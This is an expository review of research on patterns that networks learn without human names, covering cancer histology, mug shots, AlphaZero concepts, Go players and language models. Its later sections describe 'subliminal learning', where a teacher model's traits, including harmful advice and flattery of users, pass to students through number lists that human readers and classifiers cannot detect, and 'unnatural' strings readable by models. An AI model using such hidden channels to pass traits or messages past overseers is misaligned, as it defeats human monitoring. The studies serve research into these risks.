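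Reitsam and colleagues checked 175 published patches of the tumour-adipose feature against this definition. All 25 of the most typical patches met it, as did 67% of the full set. None of the 125 patches without the feature met it. In most of the mismatches, the tumour cells lay near fat but were separated from it by a little tissue or mucus. Members of both original teams took part in this comparison, but the two discoveries were independent.

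The pathologists' definition may be the better one. Among 138 cancers without direct contact between tumour and fat, 45 still had the tumour-adipose feature, and these patients did not have significantly shorter survival than the rest. The sample is too small to rule out a modest difference, but direct contact may be what matters. If so, the network's cluster is a looser version of the same sign, because the second network grouped patches by general appearance and not by whether tumour and fat cells were touching.

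Later evidence supports SARIFA as a predictor of survival in bowel cancer. Reitsam, Märkl and colleagues (2026), in *Direct tumour–adipocyte contact / Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Area (TAC/SARIFA)*, combined seven groups of patients, totalling 5,932 people. After adjustment for factors such as stage, patients with the sign were about 1.8 times as likely to die of their cancer at any given time as patients without it. All the studies looked back at existing records, and the pathologists who developed the sign ran several of them. The evidence is weaker for other cancers. Mikhaleva and colleagues report that the only study of prostate cancer found no significant difference in survival.

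Other networks' predictions have also been linked to fat. In data on more than 4,000 people, *Deep learning‐based H&E‐derived risk scores in colorectal cancer* (2026) found direct contact between tumour and fat more often in patients whom networks had rated high-risk. *Predicting lymph node metastasis from primary tumor histology and clinicopathologic factors* (2023) trained a network to predict whether the cancer had spread to the lymph nodes. The network's most predictive cluster also contained fat, though with more inflammation and fewer tumour cells.

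The network was therefore not clearly first, but the pathologists' discovery makes its result more convincing, because two independent searches are unlikely to have found the same meaningless pattern. The feature had also always been visible. Tumour cells and fat cells are easy to see under a microscope, and pathologists had names for both, but they had not realised that finding the two together was important.

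### Naming what a network reads in a mug shot

In *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024) developed a general procedure for turning a network's predictions into hypotheses people can test. They trained a network on mug shots from Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, to predict whether a judge would jail the defendant before trial, not how the defendant would behave. Its AUC was only 0.625, partly because judges are inconsistent, but the quarter of defendants with the highest scores were 20 percentage points more likely to be jailed than the quarter with the lowest.

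Age, sex, race, skin tone, ratings of traits such as trustworthiness, and ordinary people's guesses about the judge's decision together explained only 22% of the variance in the network's predictions. When people saw two real mug shots and chose the defendant more likely to go to jail, they were right 51.4% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

A heat map did not help. When the researchers made one for a network that predicts age, it highlighted nearly the whole face, because age shows almost everywhere. They also couldn't just change the pixels in whatever direction raised the prediction, because the result no longer looked like a face. They therefore trained a second network to generate realistic mug shots and changed the picture only in ways that this network could produce. Starting from one artificial face, they could make two versions that were otherwise as similar as possible,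 one with a 13% predicted chance of jail and the other with a 41% chance.

The researchers first tested the method on age. People picked the older face in 97.8% of the altered pairs, and most of their descriptions mentioned age or hair colour. They then showed 54 people pairs of faces that differed in predicted detention and told them after each guess whether they were right. Accuracy started near 50% and reached 67% after 30 pairs.

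The researchers asked the participants what had changed in the faces. They did not interpret the faces themselves, because they might have seen whatever they expected to see. Nearly 40% of the participants said that one face looked better groomed. Another 343 people then rated real mug shots for grooming, and their ratings were correlated with the network's predictions.

To find a second feature, the researchers retrained the network on pairs of jailed and released defendants who were equally well groomed. Grooming could no longer distinguish the two, so the new altered faces had to differ in some other way. This time, people most often said that one face looked fuller or heavier. Judges released well-groomed defendants and full-faced defendants more often. In a separate experiment, people acting as judges did the same with faces that the researchers had altered at random, which suggests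 that the features themselves can affect such decisions.

The two features were new even to professionals. In a small test, fifteen staff at a public defender's office and a legal aid society predicted judges' decisions about as well as the network did, but they rarely mentioned grooming or heaviness. They seem to have used different cues from the network, because combining their guesses with its predictions explained about twice as much of the variance in judges' decisions as either did alone.

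### How much stayed without a name

The bowel cancer and mug shot studies both measured how much of the network's score their descriptions explained. The retinal studies did not.

| Description | Variance in the network's score that it explains |
|---|---|
| Bowel cancer: nine facts from patients' records | 18% |
| Bowel cancer: ten clusters described in words | 57–61% |
| Bowel cancer: all 200 clusters | 73–80% |
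| Mug shots: grooming and full face | 6% |
| Mug shots: those two and all familiar features | 27% |

The design of the bowel cancer network probably helped. It processes each patch of an image separately and then averages the results, so researchers could look at a single patch and find much of the signal in it. The mug shot network has no such natural pieces, and a cue like age affects the whole face. The signal in the retina may also be spread out, since many small differences seem to contribute.

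Some of the other 73% of the mug shot score reflects variation in the network's predictions that is unrelated to what judges do, rather than features people have yet to name. Ludwig and Mullainathan found that grooming and full face explained 0.6% of the variance in judges' actual decisions, about a fifth of the 3.3% that the network explained. The share that grooming explains is also an underestimate, because two people who rated the same face for grooming agreed only weakly, though averaging about eleven ratings per face removes much of this noise. The researchers stopped after two features, and further rounds might have found more.

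The procedure relies on people to name the features, so no number of rounds could find one that the participants have no concept for, as Ludwig and Mullainathan acknowledge. It also cannot find a pattern that its generator is unable to produce, because that pattern will never appear in the altered faces. Faint static like that in adversarial examples would probably be lost at this step. The procedure is therefore best at finding familiar things in unexpected roles, such as grooming in a courtroom or fat beside a tumour. To learn a pattern that has no name, people would have to practise on examples until they could use it without describing it, as chess grandmasters have tried to do with ideas from AlphaZero.

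## Does a superhuman chess program use concepts that grandmasters lack?

Chess is a good place to look for patterns that humans have not named. Players have recorded their ideas about the game for centuries, so it is fairly clear what humans already know, and programs have played better than any human for decades. DeepMind's AlphaZero program learned chess without seeing any human games, so it cannot have copied the ideas it shares with grandmasters. It may also have ideas that they never found.

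### How AlphaZero learns

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a tree search. The network takes in a position and computes

(p, v) = f(position),

where p gives each possible move a probability and v is the expected result, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. The search then tries out promising moves, the replies to them, the answers to those replies, and so on. It uses the network to evaluate each new position and spends more time on the lines that turn out well. The move it settles on is usually better than the network's first guess.

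The program generates training data by playing against itself. Training adjusts the network's weights to move p closer to the probabilities the search produced and v closer to the result of the game. The network learns to approximate the search's results without searching, so later searches start from better estimates.

### Human ideas in a self-taught network

In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) looked for familiar chess ideas in the network's activations. They defined a concept as any rule that assigns a number to a position. A simple rule gives 1 if the player to move still has both bishops and 0 otherwise. More complicated rules score how safe the king is or how freely the pieces can move. The researchers took many of their rules from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program, and wrote 116 of their own.

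For each concept, the researchers trained a linear probe to predict the concept's value from a weighted sum of the activations at one layer. They trained it on up to 100,000 positions from human games and tested it on others. Repeating this for every layer and for networks saved at different points in training showed when and where each concept became readable.

For many concepts, the probes did poorly until about 32,000 of the million training steps, and then their accuracy rose quickly. In the trained network, accuracy increased from layer to layer, usually levelling off by about the tenth of the 20 main layers. The same probes did badly on the raw positions and on untrained networks, so training must have made these concepts easier for the probes to detect.

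A readable concept is not necessarily one that the network uses, as the work on race in chest X-rays showed. McGrath and colleagues therefore also tried to predict v, the network's estimate of the result, from a few concepts. After 2,000 steps, v was already related to material (the total value of a side's pieces) and control of space. King safety, threats and mobility became important mainly after 32,000. By 128,000 steps, the relative values of the pieces implied by v were close to those that beginners learn from books. These are still correlations, but they connect the concepts to the network's own output.

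The study also found much that human concepts did not explain. The probes' accuracy levelled off halfway through the network, so McGrath and colleagues concluded that the later layers were either choosing moves or computing something not on their list of concepts. Stockfish's material score became harder to predict from the later layers after 100,000 training steps. When the researchers split the activations into parts without using human labels, they could not explain most of the parts in the later layers.

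Some of what a chess network learns is arbitrary rather than a discovery about chess. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times from different random starting weights and compared the networks' replies to a well-known opening, the Ruy Lopez. Two networks gave one reply a probability of about 90%, and the other two favored a different reply about as strongly. Human experts consider the two replies about equally good. An unfamiliar pattern in a single network could likewise be a quirk of its training run.

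### From a preferred line to a concept vector

A probe can only find concepts that somebody has already written down. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) started from the program's choices instead. They collected positions from AlphaZero's games in which two late versions of the program preferred different moves. The stronger version was rated 75 Elo points higher, enough to score about 61% against the weaker one. If two such strong versions disagree, the right move probably depends on something AlphaZero learned late.

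In each position, the search produces a line of play that it prefers and others that it rejects. The researchers passed the positions along both kinds of line through the network and recorded the activations at a chosen layer. They then looked for a concept vector v (a list of weights, not the expected result from before) that scores the preferred line at least as high as the rejected one at every step:

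minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + … + |vₙ|, so that v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ for every step t.

Here z⁺ₜ stands for the activations after t moves of the preferred line, z⁻ₜ for those after t moves of the rejected line, and the dot for a weighted sum. Minimising the total size of the weights pushes most of them to zero, so the concept depends on only a few of the layer's numbers. An all-zero vector would meet the condition as written, so the calculation must also exclude it, for example by requiring a minimum gap between the two scores.

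Suppose a layer had only three numbers, which were (4, 2, 7) after the preferred move and (4, 6, 3) after the rejected one. The vector (0, 0, 1) meets the condition, with scores of 7 and 3. The vector (0, −1, 0) also meets it, with scores of −2 and −6, so one comparison leaves many candidate vectors. Schut and colleagues narrowed them down by also comparing the preferred line with rejected lines that branch off from it later. Problems of this kind are convex, so a computer cannot get stuck on a solution that is better than those near it but not the best overall.

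Sometimes the point of a plan is to prevent something, such as the loss of a piece. To capture this, the researchers reversed the inequality, so that the preferred line scores lower on the vector. They ignored pairs of lines that the search rated about equally good, since the choice between them might be arbitrary.

### Teaching a weaker network

The calculation produces many vectors, and some describe only a single position. Schut and colleagues therefore kept a concept only if they could teach it to another network. They first found the concept's prototypes, which are other positions where the same vector separates the preferred line from a rejected one. The student network was the most recent earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished program in fewer than 20% of the prototypes.

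The student then practised on some of the prototypes, adjusting its weights to bring its move probabilities closer to the finished program's. The researchers tested it on prototypes it had not seen, measuring

agreement = positions where student and teacher prefer the same move ÷ all test positions.

For comparison, Schut and colleagues trained other students on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The students that practised on prototypes improved much more on the concept being taught. In the examples the researchers plotted, a student learned as much from 50 passes through a small set of prototypes as from 10,000 to 250,000 steps of ordinary self-play. The prototype-trained students also improved more on random positions than the students trained on those positions, so they must have learned some general chess from the prototypes too.

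This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts.

### Comparing AlphaZero's games with human games

To pass the second filter, a concept had to fit AlphaZero's games better than human games. Schut and colleagues ran positions from both through AlphaZero's network and counted the independent directions in which the activations varied in layers 19 and 23, where they searched for concepts. Layer 19 had 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for grandmasters' games. Layer 23, which feeds into the choice of move, had 6,771 and 6,544.

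They then extracted a set of basic directions from each collection of games and tried to rebuild each concept vector as a weighted sum of them:

novelty = error using directions from human games − error using directions from AlphaZero's games.

A positive score means that AlphaZero's games provide better building blocks for the concept. The researchers kept a concept only if its score was positive no matter how many directions they used. This filter removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the teaching test. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the teaching test, and 17 or 18 of those would also pass this filter.

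The score is weaker evidence of novelty than it seems. The concept vectors came from AlphaZero's own games, which favors directions from those games over directions from human games. The score also compares only positions reached in games, so an idea that grandmasters know might look new because it seldom comes up in human play. The score can help select concepts to show experts, but only the experts can tell whether the ideas are new to them.

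### Four world champions take the test

All four participating grandmasters were current or former world champions. Each received puzzles for three or four concepts, usually four puzzles per concept in each test, and no two players studied the same set of concepts. The puzzles came without any label or description of the concept behind them.

In the first phase, the players looked for the best continuation in each position. In the second, they saw the same positions with AlphaZero's preferred lines. In the third, they tried new positions based on the same concepts. Schut and colleagues randomly assigned positions to the first and third phases and counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

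| Grandmaster | Solved before study | Solved after study | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 |

The published change for the fourth player is 6 points, which would fit 7 out of 16. Schut and colleagues say each player saw 36 to 48 puzzles, but this seems to count the first set twice, once as a test and once as study material. The number of different positions was 24 to 31.

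Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small, because eight rises, three ties and two falls with that average imply at least 0.3. The gain is probably still more than luck, but the evidence is less decisive than it would be with a standard error of 0.12.

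### A pawn on h6

In one of the puzzles given to the players, White is to make the ninth move. The grandmaster put a bishop on e3, a natural square that brings the piece into play and helps control the centre. AlphaZero's plan also puts the bishop on e3, but it plays 9.Bg5 first.

1. Black attacks the bishop by moving a pawn to h6, and White retreats to e3. The bishop is now where the grandmaster wanted it, but Black has an extra pawn move on the board.
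2. Black castles. White's knight captures on d4, a black pawn recaptures, and White's queen takes that pawn.
3. Black plays a knight to g4, which uncovers an attack by Black's bishop on the queen.
4. White does not save the queen. A pawn takes the knight on g4, Black's bishop takes the queen, and White's bishop on e3 takes that bishop.

White has given up a queen, conventionally worth nine points, for a knight and a bishop worth six together. Players who sacrifice a queen normally do so for an immediate gain such as checkmate, but here White goes on developing pieces. White stands better because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king vulnerable, and the same sacrifice would lose without that pawn.

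In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move and later pushes and sacrifices a pawn in front of its own king. The grandmaster missed this idea too, and called the pawn push "not natural" after seeing the solution. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for the concept before studying it and two of four afterwards.

The similarity between the two positions is hard to put into words. Schut and colleagues describe the concept roughly as using tactics against an opponent's weaknesses to reach long-term goals, often by improving the placement of the pieces. That description would also fit a great many ordinary games. They tried to make it more precise by relating the vector to concepts that already have names, and found links to control of space and to recapturing pieces, which fit the puzzles but wouldn't lead anyone to 9.Bg5.

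### Concept, calculation or practice

A grandmaster might miss AlphaZero's move because the program calculated further, not because the grandmaster lacks a concept. The experiment with student networks suggests that this is not the full explanation, because the students learned to prefer many of the right moves without any search. The position must therefore contain some sign of the right move that a network can detect after training on similar positions. A grandmaster might also know about a risky plan but avoid it because a human opponent with limited time is easier to beat in other ways.

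It is also unclear how new the ideas are. Schut and colleagues use "superhuman knowledge" both for knowledge that humans do not have and for new ways of reasoning with knowledge they do have. The puzzles they describe fit the second meaning better. Provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen are both old ideas, but their combination in that position surprised the grandmasters. The tumour cells beside fat were likewise a new combination of familiar elements.

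The scores may have risen for other reasons too. After seeing a dozen surprising answers, a player might learn to distrust the natural move and look for a stranger one, which would help with any puzzle of this sort, whatever the concept. All the grandmasters studied AlphaZero's solutions before the final test, and there was no control group that studied solutions to puzzles about unrelated concepts. The student networks did have a control of this kind, which used random positions.

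Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the players may have improved by changing their general approach rather than by learning particular concepts, but argue that players at this level look for non-obvious ideas anyway. That is reasonable, but one player solved none of the first 12 puzzles, so a general change of approach could still have helped. A better experiment would have two groups of players study different concepts and test both groups on all of them. If the players had learned particular concepts, each group would improve most on the concepts it studied.

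It is also hard to check the players' understanding, because the concepts have no names or definitions. The pathologists in the bowel cancer study could sort new patches by whether they contained the tumour-adipose feature. The grandmasters had no similar task, such as sorting mixed puzzles by concept, so it is unclear whether they saw the puzzles for one concept as belonging together. Schut and colleagues suggest that a truly new concept may need a new word.

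### What the teaching filter leaves out

The grandmasters saw only concepts that had already passed a test of whether a network could learn them from a small set of examples. So even if a larger and better-controlled study confirmed that grandmasters can learn every concept they are shown, it would not follow that people can learn all of AlphaZero's concepts.

Most of the rejected 97.6% of vectors probably did not represent useful chess knowledge. Some may have fitted only one position, and others may have been noise. But a concept that takes a million examples to learn, or that makes sense only alongside many others, would also have been rejected, and the results don't distinguish these cases. The success of the remaining concepts doesn't show how many of the rejected ones people could learn.

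Passing the filter does not guarantee that people can learn a concept either. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero, with the same design and much of the same experience, so it might learn patterns that would mean nothing to a person. It might also fail to learn something a person could grasp from one good explanation. The five concepts on which the grandmasters did not improve could be ones that only the student can learn, but each test had only about four puzzles, so the lack of improvement could also be due to chance.

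The search for vectors could find only concepts that correspond to a single direction in the activations and depend on few of the layer's numbers. An earlier version of the study, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), acknowledges that it found only a subset of all possible concepts. The grandmasters' results support the claim that some exceptional players can learn some of the unfamiliar ideas in AlphaZero. The method could not determine whether a network could hold a concept that no human could grasp.

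### Newer work on chess networks

*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) used learned dictionaries, similar in purpose to sparse autoencoders, to split a chess network's activations into separate features. The researchers guessed what each feature meant from the squares that activated it most, wrote the guess as a rule, and measured how often the rule matched the feature's activations. Three chess players also rated how consistent and how complex the features seemed. Testing guesses this way is clearly better than trusting a few striking examples, but it works only for features that somebody can write a rule for.

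Descriptions in ordinary language have the same limitation. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (2026) compares its approach to methods that propose, in words, how two groups of examples differ and then score the proposals. It also describes ACT-Eval, which checks chess commentary by splitting it into single claims and testing the factual ones with chess software. Such checks are useful because language models can now give reasons for a move in fluent English, which *AI Finds A Way* (2026) predicts will speed up human learning. But a comment can be true of the position and be unrelated to why the program chose the move.

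A computation found inside a network may not determine which move the network plays. Earlier research found evidence that the network in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, looks ahead at future moves. According to *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), learned preferences can override this look-ahead. Similarly, a network could contain a concept vector that separates good lines from bad ones and still play a bad line because something else overrides it.

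The concepts may also not apply beyond familiar kinds of position. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) examined a network that plays standard chess at a rating of 2750, which is world-class for a human. In Chess960, where the pieces on the back row start in a shuffled order, its play dropped closer to amateur level. The rules for moving the pieces are almost the same, so much of its skill must have depended on the usual starting position. This network learned from Stockfish's evaluations and plays without search, so the result may not apply to AlphaZero. Schut and colleagues tested their concepts only in standard chess, and testing them in Chess960 would be a simple way to find out how general they are.

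### Go professionals after AlphaGo

Four grandmasters are too few to show whether people generally learn from superhuman programs. There is much more data on professional Go players, because AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol in March 2016 gave them all a reason to study a program's moves.

Shin, Kim and Kim (2020), in *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, analysed 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals from 2014 to 2020. For each move, they used the program Leela Zero to calculate

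gap = chance of winning after the program's move − chance of winning after the player's move.

The average gap was about 3.5 percentage points. It hardly changed in the year and a half after AlphaGo's victory, when players could study the program's moves but not its evaluations. It fell markedly after October 2017, when free programs such as Leela Zero became available, which let players try any move and see how the program would reply and how the estimated chance of winning changed. Players doing military service without access to the programs did not improve.

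Shin, Kim and Kim conclude that players learned from the programs' reasoning rather than from their moves alone. The timing fits this conclusion, but the free programs also offered unlimited practice with instant feedback, which could have improved play without explaining anything. The "reasoning" that players saw consisted of win probabilities and possible continuations, much like the lines that the chess grandmasters studied, with no explanation of the programs' concepts in words.

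A larger study, *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023), used another program, KataGo, to evaluate 5.8 million moves by professional Go players from 1950 to 2021, taking only the first 60 moves of each game. The quality of play had been fairly flat for 66 years and then rose sharply after 2016 and 2017.

Players also began to depart from known sequences earlier. In each game, the researchers found the first move that produced a sequence not found in any earlier professional game in their collection. Before superhuman programs, these new moves lowered a player's chance of winning by about 0.61 percentage points more than other moves did. Afterwards, the difference was about 0.09 points, even though the other moves had also improved. The data cannot establish whether the new moves caused the better play.

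The researchers tested in several ways whether the players had simply memorised the programs' moves. About 60% of human moves differed from KataGo's choice, and these improved too. So did replies to opponents who had just departed from the program's preferred line. Moves 21 to 50 also got better, even though nearly every game has reached a new sequence by move 21 and memorised answers are of little use from then on. The players had evidently learned something they could apply to unfamiliar positions, but the study cannot show which ideas they had learned.

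In the 2020 study, professionals showed no clear improvement between moves 51 and 140, where they were furthest behind the program. Shin, Kim and Kim suggest that these positions may be too complex, and vary too much from game to game, for players to discover or learn new principles. Players may also have spent more time studying openings, where the same positions recur often enough to make studying them worthwhile.

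## Do language models learn from patterns in text that readers cannot see?

Go professionals improved by studying the output of stronger programs, though nobody can list the ideas they picked up. Language models, which are networks that predict the next word or number in a text, also learn from each other's output. Developers often train one model to imitate text written by another, which is called distillation. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found in *Subliminal Learning* that this can pass on traits unrelated to what the text is about. *Nature* published the full study in April 2026.

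### Owls in lists of numbers

The researchers took two copies of one model, such as a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. They told one copy, the teacher, that it loved owls, and asked it to continue lists of numbers such as 285, 574, 384. They threw away any reply that was not a plain list of numbers and trained the other copy, the student, on the rest. Then they asked the student questions such as what its favourite animal was.

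After training on lists of numbers, student models named their teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026). Control students, whose teacher had no favourite, also trained on lists of numbers but gave the same answers 12% of the time. The numbers must therefore have differed in some way that depended on the teacher's preference.

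The effect also occurred when the teacher wrote computer code or step-by-step reasoning. Students of a teacher that gave harmful advice also began to give harmful answers, even after the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

Cloud and colleagues read many of the lists and found no sign of the traits. Language models asked to classify the lists could not do it reliably. Putting lists into a model's prompt as examples, instead of training it on them, did not reveal the trait reliably either.

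Lists from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher changed GPT-4.1 nano students but not students based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Although they are different models, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o could pass traits to each other. The researchers think this is because both grew out of the same partly trained network. They concluded that the effect needs a shared base model, meaning that teacher and student start from the same weights.

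### Why matching any output helps

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain this. If a teacher and a student start with the same weights, one small enough step of training the student to match the teacher's outputs moves the student's weights towards the teacher's, whatever the inputs are.

The idea fits in one line of algebra. Let Δ be the small change in weights that turned the shared starting model into the teacher, and let J be a table of how much each output changes when each weight changes. On any input, the teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. A training step that shrinks the squared difference changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the size of the step. To see how far this goes in the teacher's direction, multiply it by Δ:

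Δ · ηJᵀJΔ = η|JΔ|² ≥ 0.

A square cannot be negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher. It moves the student closer unless the two models' outputs on that input are the same.

A network with one adjustable weight, w, shows why it matters that the teacher and student start as identical copies. The network multiplies its input by w, then multiplies the result by 3 to get its answer and by 2 to get a spare output not used in the task. Both copies start at w = 1, and training on the task moves the teacher to w = 1.5. For an input of 0.4, the teacher's spare output is then 1.2 and the student's is 0.8. If the student adjusts w until its spare output matches, its w also becomes 1.5, and all its answers match the teacher's. But a student that multiplies by −2 to get its spare output can match 1.2 only by moving w to −1.5, which gives every answer the wrong sign.

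Cloud and colleagues tried the same thing with a small network that reads handwritten digits, in a set-up that *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail. The teacher has ten outputs for the ten digits and some spare ones that its training ignores. The student starts from the same weights as the teacher did and is trained only to match the spare outputs on images of random noise. It then classifies real digits much better than chance, even though it was never trained on a digit or a label. Li, Ying and colleagues found that this depends on the number of spare outputs, because too few carry little information, and that noise works better than structured pictures.

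The theorem covers a single small training step, while language models train for thousands. It also doesn't guarantee a noticeable change in the student's behaviour.

### How much must the models share?

In larger models the effect is fragile. Most experiments with openly available models use LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights of a Qwen model instead. The effect also depended on the standing instruction that precedes each conversation. In one test, students named the wolf 50.4% of the time under the instruction used in training but only 12.9% with no instruction, compared with 8.9% for the untrained model.

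Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did get a small model to acquire preferences when they trained all its weights. They also found that preferences can pass between models that started from different weights. They did thousands of training runs with two families of open research models, Pythia and OLMo, and counted the students that gave the target animal a higher probability than any control student did.

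| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median gain in those runs, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, different starting weights and training text | 37% | 2.5 |
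| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer can occur without a shared base model, but it is usually far weaker. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability.

Tang and colleagues also found part of the pattern. They replaced every number in the training lists with one drawn at random, matching only how often the teacher began a list with each number. This removed any link between a number and its neighbours. Pythia students still acquired 40–92% as much of the preference as before, and OLMo students 5–36%. Shuffling the numbers across lists had nearly eliminated the effect in larger models, so those models probably rely more on the order of the numbers. In Pythia, though, much of the hidden signal is in how often each number appears. Anyone could count these frequencies, but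 they couldn't tell from them which animal the teacher liked.

### What connects a number to an animal?

A model with a preference for cats might write more nines because cats are said to have nine lives. A careful reader could work out such a link. The link between the preference and the numbers could instead be an accident of the model's weights, with no meaning outside that model.

*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) tested this by adding the same random noise to the weights of the teacher and student. If the links were meaningful, the noise should have drowned them out. Instead, the shift in preference became 1.9 times as large in Gemma, a small Google model, and 1.3 times as large in Meta's Llama. This is good evidence that accidental links matter, although the paper acknowledges that it does not show these links are the whole explanation.

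*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) traces the link between the numbers and the preference through the models' activations. Telling a teacher model to love cats shifts its activations in a particular direction. The shift affects what the model writes about animals and, by accident, which numbers it prefers. A student model that learns to reproduce those numbers learns roughly the same shift, and so acquires the love of cats. When the researchers removed this direction from the teacher's activations while it was writing its lists of numbers, the students acquired almost none of the preference. Interference between features in superposition could explain why the shift also affects the numbers.

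Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, changed a model's stated favourite animal without using a teacher model. They generated uniformly random numbers and estimated how training on each one would affect the model's favourite. In their example, 713 and 704 favour the elephant and 64 counts against it. They then trained a fresh copy on the same lists but had it skip some of the unhelpful numbers, and its stated favourite changed. The most effective numbers differed between models, even those trained by the same recipe from different random seeds. The original lists contained nothing about elephants. The researchers introduced the signal by choosing which numbers to train on, and they needed the model to make that choice.

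### Getting the trait back into words

The same dependence on the model makes it possible to decode the lists. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) searched for the instruction that would make a teacher's lists most probable. In theory, with enough data, the instruction the teacher received fits better than any other.

The researchers could not try every possible instruction, so they put a block of adjustable numbers where the instruction would go and tuned it until the model predicted the lists well. They then asked the model to state its instruction in words, sampled many versions sentence by sentence, and kept those that best predicted the lists. Of 20 recovered instructions, 18 named the right animal. One described an assistant with "a profound love for cats". When a separate language model proposed instructions from examples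 and scores, none of its 20 final answers named the animal.

The method also recovered the animal from lists that had almost no effect on Llama students. Those lists contained the trait in a form that the model could decode, but ordinary training failed to pick it up. Recovery was much less reliable when the researchers had given the teacher its preference by changing its activations directly, perhaps because no short instruction describes such a change well. Still, this pattern that people cannot read often has a short, accurate description in English. Researchers need access to the model's weights to find that description, since they cannot get it from reading the numbers.

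### Strings that several models can read

In *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied text that looks like noise to people but has meaning for many models. They began with a sentence, shuffled its words and added exclamation marks. A program then changed the string one piece at a time, keeping the changes that made two models, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B, more likely to translate it back into the original. A sentence about Carly, who collected seven starfish with five arms each and one seastar with 14, became a string containing "algebra dinner! absolutely 7 do): shortly".

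The researchers gave models these strings as background and asked questions about them in ordinary English. One set of questions was about invented facts, mostly about companies that do not exist, so that models could not answer from memory. The other set was 100 fairly easy math word problems. The table shows the average accuracy of five models, including GPT-4o, that were not used in the search.

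| Background text | Invented facts | Word problems |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary English | 98% | 88% |
| Shuffled words with added symbols | 54% | 27% |
| Unnatural text | 80% | 54% |

With unnatural text, the models recovered 82.0% of their ordinary accuracy on the invented facts and 61.6% on the word problems. The strings also work on models other than the two used to shape them, but the shuffled text accounts for a good part of the score on the invented facts.

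Duan and colleagues also took 1,000 instructions with example answers, translated the instructions into unnatural text, and trained three models on the result. With GPT-4o as the judge, these models beat versions trained on the ordinary instructions 49.7% of the time on average, practically a tie.

The tie is less impressive than it sounds, because the answers were still in ordinary English and a model can learn a lot about how to reply from the answers alone. On a separate collection of test questions, the largest model scored 76.0% after training on ordinary instructions, 74.8% on unnatural ones and 62.7% on random strings. The unnatural instructions clearly helped, but training on random strings was enough to reach most of that score.

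Models seem to process the strings by identifying the original words and inferring how they fit together. Deleting a word from the original sentence usually changed a model's activations more than deleting one of the added pieces. Performance fell substantially when the researchers excluded the original words, so they acknowledge that the text is not wholly unnatural.

Duan and colleagues argue that the strings contain more than keywords, because models did much worse on word problems cut down to their most influential words. That comparison is not quite fair, because the shortened problem in the published example has lost the number 14, so it cannot be solved, whereas the unnatural version keeps all three numbers. They also did not test people, who might do better than expected if they knew that the string was a scrambled word problem.

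### Is the pattern in the text or in the model?

In the relabelled image datasets, hidden patterns counted as features of the photographs because a new network could use them to recognise real cats. Unnatural text passes a similar test, since models that had no part in making it can answer questions about it. The evidence that it contains a feature of the text is therefore stronger, but that feature is mostly the ordinary meaning of familiar words, obscured by clutter.

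The owl lists mostly fail the test. Their unusual frequencies are a real property of the text that a statistician with enough lists could detect, but the connection between those frequencies and owls lies largely in the weights of one family of models. The preference for owls is a feature if the word means an internal quantity that a network uses, but the lists generally don't contain a feature in the sense of an input pattern that stands for owls, because another model can read the same numbers and learn nothing about owls.

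A method by Ishaq Aden-Ali and colleagues, which Hu and colleagues repeated, provides a better candidate for an illegible feature of text. Hu and colleagues started with 740,000 pairs of answers, each with one marked as better. They used a small model to select the 25,000 pairs in which an instruction to flatter the user most increased the model's preference for the answer marked as better. Aden-Ali and colleagues had found that pairs chosen this way look unrelated to the instruction. Yet training on only the first 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) of each answer in these pairs made the small model and four unrelated models more likely to agree with users' stated beliefs.

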